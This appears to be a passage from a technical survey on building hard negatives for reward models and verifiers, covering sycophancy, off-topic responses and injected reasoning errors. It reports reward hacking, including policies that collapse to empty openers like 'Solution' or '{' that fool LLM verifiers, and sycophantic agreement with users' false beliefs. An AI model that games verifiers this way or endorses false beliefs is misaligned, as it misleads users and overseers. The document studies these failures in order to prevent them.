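To make a response sycophantic, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make it more agreeable without overdoing it, for instance by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. This mostly changes the tone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses "sycophancy" more specifically to mean endorsing a user's false belief.

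Suppose someone writes, "Lightning never strikes the same place twice, so I'm going to shelter under a tree that has already been hit. Good plan?"

| | Plain | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the belief | No. Lightning can hit the same tree again, so get into a building or a car. | It's smart to plan ahead! But lightning can hit the same tree again, so get into a building or a car. |
| Accepts the belief | Yes. That tree is a safe place to wait out the storm. | Great thinking! That tree is a safe place to wait out the storm. |

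An edit that only adds flattery doesn't change whether the response accepts the user's belief. If the reward model gives a bonus $w_f$ for flattery and $w_a$ for accepting the belief, the two versions' scores differ by $w_f$, because $w_a$ cancels. Training on such pairs can therefore reduce $w_f$ to zero without changing $w_a$. The reward model would then prefer an answer that has no compliments but accepts the user's belief, even if that answer could get someone killed.

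In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on, the winner and the loser can fall in different rows because they started out as different responses. This happens only if the original responses were already in different rows, or if GPT-4o took "validating their perspective" as an instruction to change the answer. The paper doesn't measure how often either happened.

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically why the rows matter. Let $y_1$ be a response that accepts the false belief in prompt $x$ and $y_0$ one that corrects it. In their idealized setting, with unlimited data and preferences that follow Bradley-Terry, the learned reward favours acceptance on average exactly when

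$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right] > 0.$$

This average includes only comparisons between the two rows, and because it averages log-odds, decisive verdicts weigh more than narrow ones. For example, suppose there are ten equally likely comparisons. If the accepting response wins 60 percent of the time in nine of them, those nine contribute $9 \times 0.405 \approx 3.6$. If it wins 1 percent of the time in the tenth, that comparison contributes $-4.6$. The total is negative, so the reward favours correction even though annotators leaned towards acceptance in nine cases out of ten. This is encouraging for constructed pairs, since a developer who knows the belief is false can label the correction as the winner every time.

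Language models also appear to represent the two behaviours separately. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found one direction in a model's internal activations for praising the user and another, nearly perpendicular to it, for agreeing with a false claim. Adding the praise direction during a response produced more compliments and left false agreement almost unchanged, while adding the agreement direction increased false agreement and barely affected praise. The study tested models that write responses, and reward models could differ, but a fix for one behaviour may not carry over to the other. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), excessive praise mostly exaggerates the quality of the user's work, which a model can do without changing its position on anything.

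Some work on reward models represents sycophancy with a single phrase. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) puts "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response in 80 percent of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20 percent, trains on these pairs, and counts how often the policy's answers contain the phrase. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses the same phrase and reports that an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47 percent in the worst case, slightly worse than random scoring. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* adds the phrase to only part of the data, so that the cue is less reliable.

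This set-up is useful because the researchers know exactly how strong the false cue is. But a policy that drops the phrase and still recommends the tree would get a perfect score in *Beyond Reward Hacking*.

### How often reward models side with a false belief

To measure whether reward models prefer responses that agree with a user's error, Shapira and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling chose agreeing responses more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

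This preference is also hard to remove from a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty by deleting one direction from the model's internal representation, but sycophancy was hard to reduce this way. They attribute this to the bias being entangled with context, which makes sense because agreeing is the right response when the user is right.

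Human preference data also favor responses that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how far responses agreed with users' claims in three collections of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the response that agreed more with the user in 28.4 percent of pairs and the one that agreed less in 19.8 percent, and the two agreed equally in the rest. The difference was 8.6 points there, 10.6 in HH-RLHF and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

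Much of that preference was for agreeing with claims that were true. The collections differed more when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Labelling every agreeing response as the loser would therefore penalize many correct answers, and the preference it was meant to correct, for agreeing with users who are wrong, would vary in size by dataset.

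### Making truth independent of the user's opinion

An older experiment suggests a better design. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts in which the user's opinion carries no information about the truth. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into statements, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented professor agreed or disagreed with each statement, and the model had to say whether it was true.

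Wei and colleagues first removed every claim that the model got wrong when no opinion was given. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the correct answers are effectively random to it, so it can't learn that truth and opinion are unrelated. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically.

After training, the models repeated users' views on politics, philosophy and language research 4.7 to 10.0 percent less often, although none of the training prompts were about matters of opinion. When users endorsed false sums, the larger models went from mostly agreeing to almost always disagreeing. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, ended up agreeing with all of the false sums, perhaps because it had been guessing and the filter had therefore kept claims that should have been removed. Sycophancy persists in more recent models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues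 tested 14 of them and found that placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

Wei and colleagues trained the policy directly, but the same idea gives constructed pairs for a reward model. Take one claim, write one prompt in which the user believes it and another in which the user doubts it, and label the true answer as the winner both times. If $w_t$ is the reward for a true answer and $w_a$ now stands for the advantage of an answer that agrees with the user over one that doesn't, the loss on the two pairs is

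$$-\log \sigma(w_t + w_a) - \log \sigma(w_t - w_a).$$

This is smallest at $w_a = 0$ for any value of $w_t$. The agreeing answer is preferred in one pair and rejected in the other, so the model learns to ignore agreement without learning to contradict people. The label comes from an existing answer key, so no editor model has to judge tone. This doesn't work for the many questions that have no answer key, such as whether modern art is lazy.

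A policy may also be sycophantic before the reward model has any influence. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Models that had only learned to imitate example responses already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. A reward model that only stopped rewarding agreement would probably leave most of this sycophancy in place. To reduce it, the reward model would have to score the correction above the agreeable mistake, and pairs that differ only in flattery don't teach it to do that.

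## Irrelevant and empty responses as negatives

A reward model trained on pairs that differ only in flattery learns about flattery and little else, so the developer has to think of each shortcut in advance. Liu and colleagues wanted RRM to work even on shortcuts that nobody had listed, which could include needless apologies. They pair a prompt with unedited responses written for other prompts, which are useless as answers however polished they are.

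### Shuffling responses between prompts

Each original example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Liu and colleagues shuffle the whole dataset twice, and each shuffle lends every prompt two responses from some other example. The question about sunlight reaching Earth might receive two answers about mending a puncture and two birthday poems. With its own two answers that makes six responses, which form 15 pairs:

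| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own two responses | 1 | The human label |
| One own response, one borrowed | 8 | The own response wins |
| Two borrowed responses | 6 | Tie |

Each original pair therefore yields 14 new ones, without an editor model. Starting from 700,000 pairs, that would add 9.8 million, most of them far too easy. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, with 0.5 as the correct value for a tie. They kept about a third of the pairs they checked, which brought the training set to 2.4 million examples, including the originals.

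The eight pairs with one borrowed response work against shortcuts because their winners and losers come from the same pool, half of it originally chosen and half originally rejected. Any trait that doesn't depend on the prompt is therefore equally common among winners and losers. For a reward model that uses only length, these pairs act like ties. The longer response won 60 percent of the original comparisons, which gives a length weight of 0.41. Adding 1.7 million evenly split pairs would lower that weight to 0.12.

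The filter should lower it further, because a model that favours length makes many of its mistakes on long borrowed responses, and the filter keeps those pairs. In the final mixture, the winners were shorter on average than the losers.

The labels are less reliable for harmful requests. About 27,000 of the comparisons come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. If the rejected response to a question about poisons gives a working recipe, and the borrowed response is a refusal from another conversation, the refusal is better, but the rule labels the recipe as better. Such cases can't have done much damage overall, because accuracy on safety questions went up.

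### Better at relevance, worse at reasoning

Both reward models below started from Gemma-2-9B and read two responses at once. The figures are percent accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| With borrowed responses (RRM) | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |

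The ordinary model was barely better than chance on Chat-Hard, so a gain of 14 points there is substantial. But the average slightly overstates RRM's improvement because it counts all four categories equally. Reasoning has several times as many pairs as Chat-Hard, so the four points lost on Reasoning amount to roughly as many pairs as the 14 points gained on Chat-Hard.

Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code are less affected by prompt-independent artifacts. That would explain why RRM didn't improve on them, but not why it got worse. The training mixture seems a more likely cause of the decline. Original comparisons make up only about 29 percent of it, and nearly all the other pairs train the model to judge whether a response belongs to its prompt. A wrong solution to an equation belongs to its prompt as much as the right one does, so the added pairs don't train the model to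 find the mistake. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can check such answers against a known solution instead.

Other groups have also found it useful to use responses borrowed from other prompts as negatives. Srivastava and colleagues' versions of RRM had a higher RewardBench average than the plain model in all six of their settings, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) calls the approach effective.

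### Does the artifact lose its influence?

In Proposition 3.2, Liu and colleagues claim that training on the original and added pairs leaves no causal arrow from the artifact $A$ to the choice $C$, which is more than these scores can support.

Without an arrow from the artifact $A$ to the label $C$, the graph implies that $A$ is independent of $C$ given the two responses, and also given the difference in quality $S$. The added pairs meet both conditions by construction. When only the prompt changes, the two responses and their artifact stay the same, so the artifact can't be what changes the label. When the developer swaps one borrowed response for another, the on-topic response still wins, so the label stays the same even though the artifact varies. An arrow from $A$ to $C$ would break these conditions, so Liu and colleagues conclude that there is none.

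This doesn't follow, because the original pairs are still in the mixture and still have their old correlation. Ties and irrelevant negatives put no limit on how the model compares two responses that are both on topic. Let $t(x,y)$ be 1 if a response was written for the prompt and 0 if it was borrowed, let $a(y)$ be 1 if it shows the artifact and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a reward model scores

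$$r(x,y) = t(x,y)\,\big[K + w\,a(y)\big].$$

With a large constant $K$ and a bonus $w \ge 0$, the three kinds of pair come out as follows:

| Pair | Score gap | Fit to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Own response against a borrowed one | $K + w\,a(y)$ | Nearly perfect for large $K$ |
| Two borrowed responses | 0 | Perfect tie |
| Two own responses | $w\,[a(y_1) - a(y_2)]$ | Best at whatever $w$ suits the original labels |

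At $K = 10$ and any $w \ge 0$, the model gives a prompt's own response at least a 99.99 percent chance of beating a borrowed one. If the artifact helps to predict the original labels, the loss is still lower with a positive $w$ than with $w = 0$, as it was before the augmentation. Adding more borrowed responses wouldn't change that. A policy in training nearly always writes about the topic it was asked about, and this reward model still rewards the artifact in on-topic responses.

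The proposition is much closer to true for a less flexible model that always adds the same bonus for the artifact, $r = K\,t(x,y) + w\,a(y)$. When one of two borrowed responses shows the artifact, their rewards differ by $w$, and the tie label pushes $w$ towards zero. In practice, then, the proposition's accuracy depends on whether a large network learns one bonus for all responses or a separate one for on-topic responses.

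Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10 percent of the chosen responses, left the rejected ones unchanged, and trained both an ordinary reward model and RRM on the resulting data. In the original pairs, a response with the prefix always beats one without it. Across all 15 pairs per prompt, before filtering and counting ties as half a win, the prefixed response wins only about 53 percent of the time.

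For the test, Gemma-2-9B wrote 8 or 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval-2, a set of instructions for comparing chatbots. The team added the prefix to each answer at random, with probability 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent, and the reward models picked the best one. All the answers were on topic and the prefix was unrelated to their quality, so an unbiased model would pick prefixed answers about as often as they occurred. The prefix influenced RRM's picks less than the ordinary model's.

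This is good evidence that the network applied what it learned from irrelevant responses to relevant ones, which the proof doesn't guarantee. But an opening phrase that is the same under every prompt is about the easiest artifact to treat the same way everywhere. Code blocks would be harder, because responses written for a programming question usually contain code and those borrowed from other prompts usually don't. The added pairs therefore train the model to reward code there whether or not it helps. Lists have a milder version of the same problem, because some kinds of prompt get them more often than others.

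### A good answer to the wrong question

Completely off-topic responses, such as a birthday poem in answer to a question about sunlight, are easy to reject. Real policies rarely produce them, but they often overlook a condition in the prompt. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) creates irrelevant responses that are much harder to catch.

*OffsetBias* uses GPT-4 to write a second instruction that is closely related to the original but needs a different answer. A weaker model such as GPT-3.5 answers the original instruction, and GPT-4 answers the altered one. (Sometimes a reference answer from an existing dataset replaces the weaker model's answer.) The answer to the original instruction is labeled the winner, so the losing response tends to be more detailed. *Self-Taught Evaluators* also alters the instruction, but *OffsetBias* deliberately makes the losing response more polished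 as well, which should teach a reward model that style can't make up for failing to answer the instruction.

GPT-4 also checks whether the two instructions mean the same thing, to guard against pairs that are too similar. It could still accept "Why is the sky blue?" and "Why is the sky blue at noon but red at sunset?" as different, although a good answer to the second also answers the first.

Park and colleagues then dropped every pair that two judge models both got right. This filter and the checks for failed generations removed about 60 percent of the material, leaving 3,062 off-topic pairs and 5,442 pairs in which the rejected response contains a deliberate error or omission.

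To keep an existing reward model from losing what it had learned, they trained an intermediate model on these pairs and some of the original training data, then merged its weights with those of the existing model. Accuracy rose from 65.1 to 80.7 percent on Chat-Hard, from 86.4 to 90.6 on Reasoning, and from 87.8 to 89.0 on Safety, but fell from 99.4 to 97.2 on Chat. Unlike RRM, this reward model didn't lose accuracy on Reasoning, perhaps because most of the added pairs contained errors and not just irrelevant text.

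Park and colleagues separated the two kinds of pair only for a judge model, which writes its verdict as text. The table shows the judge's percent accuracy on three tests. LLMBar covers instruction following, HHH covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench has human verdicts on chatbot answers.

| Training data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |
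| Without off-topic pairs | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| Without erroneous pairs | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

Off-topic pairs evidently teach a narrow skill, since they matter a great deal on LLMBar and hardly at all elsewhere. Park and colleagues made these pairs by slightly adapting a method used to build part of LLMBar, and Chat-Hard includes LLMBar pairs. Some of the gain on Chat-Hard may therefore come from training on the same type of question as the test. That can't explain the whole gain, since the full dataset also raised the judge's accuracy on LLMBar's manually written cases from 57.6 to 71.7 percent.

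The reward model also got worse at some things. Park and colleagues assembled 80 test cases for six biases. On cases where a long wrong answer competes with a shorter right one, the reward model improved from 7 correct out of 17 to 14. But it fell from 11 out of 12 to 7 on cases about familiar knowledge, where the prompt asks for something that differs from a well-known saying or fact and the wrong response gives the familiar version. It also remained poor at cases where the user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text and the wrong response summarizes an imaginary one, getting 6 out of 13 correct, down from 7.

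Twelve cases are too few to measure the size of the loss. The loss is still surprising, because an answer that gives the familiar version has also missed what the prompt asked for. Park and colleagues take the loss as a sign that their pairs don't cover every bias.

Park and colleagues also warn that a collection of counterexamples creates a bias in the opposite direction, and they advise against training on it alone. GPT-4 wrote all of the off-topic losers, so a reward model could learn to give lower scores to GPT-4's style. They think this may be part of why the data work, since most preferred responses in ordinary preference data come from GPT-4. That effect would help only with datasets that have the same skew. RRM has less of this risk because its winners and losers come from the same pool.

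### Openers that earn a reward without an answer

Some verifiers can reward a response that isn't about anything. A verifier here is a language model that is given a question, a reference answer and one response, and classifies the response as correct or incorrect. Developers use these verifiers for reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, where a simple script would reject right answers in unexpected formats.

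Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run collapsed. Their policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, consisting only of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, puts the share of such outputs at 94 percent.

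Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses on five sets of questions, three in mathematics and two covering broader subjects. The responses were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. A verifier should reject all of them, but on average Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent, GPT-4o 14.6 percent, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4 percent and o1 6.0 percent. Newer models have replaced all five, but open models like Llama and Qwen were common choices as verifiers.

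Zhao and colleagues addressed this problem by adding truncated solutions as negatives. They started with an existing dataset of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a yes-or-no label from Qwen2.5-72B. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical one is a statement that we need to find the mode, median and average of the donations. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as incorrect, made sure that none matched the ten test responses, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined 180,000 examples.

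A verifier judges one response at a time, so these are single labelled examples rather than constructed pairs. The edit still determines the label, which is wrong only if the first sentence already gives the answer, as it might for a very short question.

The table shows how often each version of the 7-billion-parameter model accepted an empty response, in percent.

| Verifier | Average | Worst combination of response and question set |
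|---|---|---|
| No training as a verifier | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Trained on those and the 20,000 truncations | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The final rate is excellent, but the truncations account for only one point of the 12.5-point drop. Most of the drop came with ordinary verifier training, and part of it may be due to the prompt, since the trained models used a different prompt from the untrained model.

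The truncations helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, where the average fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. On the other four sets, the model trained without them was already at or near zero. The reduction on NaturalReasoning matters because if a verifier accepts "Thought process:" 11 percent of the time, a policy that can solve fewer than 11 percent of the questions gets more reward by writing those two words than by trying to answer.

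There is little sign that adding 20,000 incorrect examples made the verifier too likely to reject responses. Its agreement with human judges was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, compared with 0.91 for the model trained without truncations. Its accuracy was half a point lower on the standard version of VerifyBench and almost two points higher on the hard version.

### How well the remedy holds up

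Untrained verifiers accept empty responses at widely different rates across studies. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols 0.4 percent of the time, while the average in Zhao and colleagues' tests was 66.8 percent.

The wording of the judging prompt may explain much of this gap. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, its average fell from 87.6 percent to zero on school mathematics and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on harder competition-style problems. A model that sees the question may work out its own answer and compare that with the reference. Leaving out the question takes less work than any retraining. It helped much less on open-ended questions, where the average fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, and responses to those often can't be judged without the question.

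Policies find such exploits without help. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a policy trained against a fine-tuned verifier of 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. After about 450 steps its reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of it then fell steeply.

Fine-tuning had made that verifier more accurate on ordinary responses but easier to fool with phrases that vouch for the answer, raising their success rate from 21.7 to 35.0 percent. Zhao and colleagues saw the opposite effect from ordinary verifier training. This may be because their trained models answer only yes or no, while the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier first writes out its reasoning, which a misleading phrase can influence. xVerify, which also answers only yes or no, accepted empty symbols 0.2 percent of the time, and its 3-billion-parameter version stayed reliable throughout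 a training run.

Zhao and colleagues' tests partly support this. Asking the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to reason before giving a verdict, and taking the majority of five verdicts, raised its average from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, so reasoning before the verdict isn't always harmful.

Gupta and Joshi note that the truncated negatives have been tested only on fixed sets of responses, with no policy trained against the resulting verifier. They also describe a related defence, in which researchers searched automatically for tokens that fool a judge model and then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. This prevented every collapse of this kind in later training runs, but a new search still found tokens that the fine-tuned judges accepted between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time.

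Truncating a response to its first sentence also covers only the beginning. Zhao and colleagues expect that phrases at the end of a solution, where a model claims to have checked its work, could mislead a verifier too. A developer could keep only these closing remarks, provided they don't include the final answer.

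## Injected factual and reasoning errors for reward models and verifiers

A solution may contain a wrong subtraction even if it ends by claiming that everything was checked. To train a reward model or verifier to find such mistakes, a developer can insert one into a correct response.

The false version of the sunlight answer, which says "eighty minutes" instead of "eight", is a useful hard negative partly because nothing else in it changes. It also reads fluently, so the reward model can't reject it for bad writing, as it could if the edit had produced "eight bicycles". And the error matters to the person asking. By contrast, changing the distance from 150 to 149 million kilometres would hardly make the answer worse, since the true average is about 149.6 million, and labelling it "worse" would add noise to the training data.

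In a response with several steps, it is hard to inject an error that matters and still have the original and corrupted versions differ in only one place, because such an error should also change the later steps.

### One wrong step in an arithmetic solution

Suppose a shop buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, keeps 36 pencils for its staff and splits the rest equally between two branches. Each branch gives away 4. How many does each branch have left?

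| Step | Correct solution | Step 2 corrupted, later steps unchanged | Step 2 corrupted, later steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 24 = 144 | 6 × 24 = 144 | 6 × 24 = 144 |
| 2 | 144 − 36 = 108 | 144 − 36 = **118** | 144 − 36 = **118** |
| 3 | 108 ÷ 2 = 54 | 108 ÷ 2 = 54 | 118 ÷ 2 = 59 |
| 4 | 54 − 4 = 50 | 54 − 4 = 50 | 59 − 4 = 55 |

With the later steps unchanged, the solution contradicts itself. Step 2 ends with 118 and step 3 begins with 108, so a verifier can find the error by comparing the two numbers, without checking the subtraction. Most real mistakes lack this mismatch, because a policy that has just written 118 will usually continue with 118. The corrupted solution also reaches the right answer. Labelling it as worse trains a reward model to judge the working as well as the answer, which is useful only if the developer wants that.

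The recomputed solution has no contradiction, so a verifier has to check the subtraction itself. But the final answer is now wrong, so a reward model that gives one score to the whole solution could fit the label by working out that the answer is 50, and learn nothing about where solutions go wrong.

Verifiers that score each step get around this. Researchers call them process reward models. If $r_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is correct, and $y_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the usual loss is

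$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big].$$

A process reward model that reads from left to right has the same input at step 2 in both corrupted solutions, so recomputing doesn't change what it learns there. Recomputing affects only steps 3 and 4, and what the model learns from those steps depends on how the developer labels them.

Researchers disagree about how to label the steps after an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes, meaning everything up to a given step, so one error makes every later prefix wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error but as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. Suppose an earlier step gives 118 instead of the correct 108. Under this rule, "118 ÷ 2 = 59" is wrong, while "108 ÷ 2 = 54" is arguably right because it returns to the correct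 number, even though the solution never acknowledges the error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a separate category, the accumulation error, for steps that are valid in themselves but rest on a false premise. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a step that only restates an earlier error can still count as correct, but one that uses it to reach a conclusion is wrong.

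I would expect the strict prefix rule to cause trouble with weak verifiers.

It labels correct divisions as wrong, and a verifier that fails to detect the bad subtraction can fit those labels only by giving late steps lower scores in general. Ending the training example at the first error avoids this.

### Checking that an injected step is really wrong

The pencil example is easy to recompute by hand. For longer arguments, Chi and Wang (2026) use a symbolic prover, a program that determines whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, they build a correct chain of logical steps, corrupt one step, and have the prover recompute the rest as if the corrupted step were true. A language model then turns both chains into ordinary prose with the same names and background, so that they differ mainly in their reasoning.

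Before accepting an error, the program tests whether the corrupted conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. Suppose those steps establish that Tom is taller than Ann, that Ann is taller than Bob, and that Tom is older than Bob. The correct next step is that Tom is taller than Bob. If the edit changes this to "Tom is older than Bob", the program rejects the edit because the new conclusion is still valid. It would accept "Bob is taller than Tom", which doesn't follow from the earlier steps. When the error is using a rule backwards, the conclusion may happen to be true, so the program checks the direction of the rule instead.

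Chi and Wang trained process reward models on this data and used them to pick the best of eight solutions to logic problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy rose from 52.8 percent for the untrained model to 59.1 percent. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose from 56.7 to 61.5 percent, only half a point above an existing model adapted to mathematics. The training transferred poorly to ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error. The Llama model's F1 score on ProcessBench, which combines missed errors and false alarms, went from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. The score was still rising as the training data grew from 5,000 to 20,000 examples, but templates for logical errors evidently cover few of the mistakes in real mathematics.

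The same data also serve as a test. On 100 chains of 7 to 10 steps, Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1 percent of steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5 percent of chains. GPT-5 scored 86.6 and 57.5 percent. The gap is about what one would expect if finding the first error took no separate skill, although Chi and Wang conclude that it is more than ordinary step classification. To find a first error at step 4, a model must judge four steps in a row correctly. If each verdict were independent and had an 86.6 percent chance of being right, all four would be right 56 percent of the time. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports a similar gap for mistakes that tool-using agents made on their own, with the best model reaching 81.6 percent on steps and 65.8 percent on first errors.

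### Six types of error and six detectors

A prover needs formal rules, so most error injection in ordinary mathematics uses an editor model. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) sorts errors into six types and injects each one separately. The editor model, Llama-3-70B, first checks whether a step can contain the chosen type of error. For example, a step that only multiplies two numbers has no historical fact to falsify. The model then continues the correct solution with a step that contains the error. The team sampled 700 training problems and 100 test problems from each of GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems), and expanded each sample to 12,000 examples.

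They trained a separate detector for each type of error. In the table below, precision is the percentage of flagged steps that contain the error, and recall is the percentage of steps containing the error that the detector flags. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5, which received only a prompt.

| Type | Example | FG-PRM: precision | Recall | ChatGPT: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the question | The question says 2 apples, the solution 3 | 42.8 | 57.1 | 40.3 | 44.0 |
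| Conflict with an earlier step | A week has 7 days, then 6 × 24 hours | 51.3 | 59.7 | 48.8 | 60.0 |
| Ignored instruction | 0.25 when the user wanted a fraction | 52.8 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| Calculation error | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 | 41.3 | 54.6 | 42.4 | 54.1 |
| False fact | Sydney is the capital of Australia | 40.3 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 47.7 |
| Invented fact | Atlantis has 1.2 million inhabitants | 58.9 | 63.5 | 89.0 | 92.0 |

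These detectors are weak by current standards, and even on calculation errors more than half of their alarms were false. Invented facts were an exception, since ChatGPT found nearly all of them. Li and colleagues credit its greater knowledge of the world, but that knowledge didn't help it with false facts. An imaginary institute or survey probably looks out of place in a mathematical solution, which would make it too easy to spot to be a good hard negative.

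When FG-PRM's six detectors picked the best of 64 solutions, the version built on Longformer, a small language model, reached 94 percent on GSM8K and 57 percent on MATH. A single network trained on the same data with plain right-or-wrong labels got 89 and 54 percent. Much of this gain may come from combining six networks rather than from naming the errors, since a single network that predicted all the error types got 90 and 54 percent. Li and colleagues attribute that network's result to the many error-free steps in its training data, which taught it to answer "no error". *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) keeps the types in one model, which predicts two kinds of error before it scores the step.

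FG-PRM adds up the logarithms of all six detectors' scores over all steps. Li and colleagues say that this keeps length from affecting the total, because a correct step scores close to 1. But this works only if the scores are very close to 1. If every detector gives a correct step 0.95, the step lowers the total by $6 \times |\ln 0.95| \approx 0.31$. Ten extra correct steps then lower it about as much as one step that a detector rates 95 percent likely to be wrong. Adding up scores this way can therefore make a verifier trained to find errors score short solutions higher.

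### What existing step-level verifiers miss

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) use injected errors in *PRMBench* to test verifiers rather than train them. They started with human-verified solutions and had GPT-4o introduce eight kinds of flaws. A ninth category contains alternative solutions with no errors. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 labelled steps. Its score combines performance on correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing gets 50.

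| What the solution contains | People | Average of 14 process reward models | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 80.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| A false statement | 84.8 | 61.5 | 73.7 |
| A contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 58.1 | 71.1 |
| A rule that doesn't apply here | 81.3 | 56.3 | 72.2 |
| An error stated with great confidence | 86.1 | 64.2 | 78.6 |
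| A missing condition | 81.6 | 54.4 | 60.3 |
| A subtly disguised error | 82.1 | 59.5 | 71.2 |
| No error, a different correct solution | 96.2 | 95.3 | 99.4 |

The high scores in the last row partly reflect a tendency to accept steps whether or not they are correct. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5 percent of correct steps but caught only 21.2 percent of wrong ones. These models had trouble detecting contradictions, even though finding one takes no mathematics, so unchanged later steps may make better training material than the pencil example suggests. Several of the models also caught late errors more often than early ones, which would be expected if their training data had made them more likely to reject late steps.

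Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92 percent of the edits correct. Few studies measure how often an editor model fails at injecting errors, and this measurement comes from solutions that people had already verified. If every failed edit produced a wrong label, up to 8 percent of the labels would be wrong. Filtering at the rates assumed earlier for Crome, which keeps wrongly labelled pairs more often than correctly labelled ones, would raise that share to about 21 percent.

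Song and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (−0.05) between seven process reward models' PRMBench scores and their accuracy at selecting a final answer from eight solutions. The evidence is limited, though, because those accuracies all fell between 72.7 and 75.1 percent, so there was little variation to correlate.

### False facts, invented sources and missing caveats

Swapping a name, number or date creates a factual error, much as a wrong subtraction creates a reasoning error. In their prompts, Li and colleagues request errors that are subtle and not immediately obvious, but their examples include placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and Mount Everest in the Andes. A reward model probably already ranks the correct responses above ones with errors like these. Another of their examples, changing the end of the American Civil War from 1865 to 1870, makes a harder negative.

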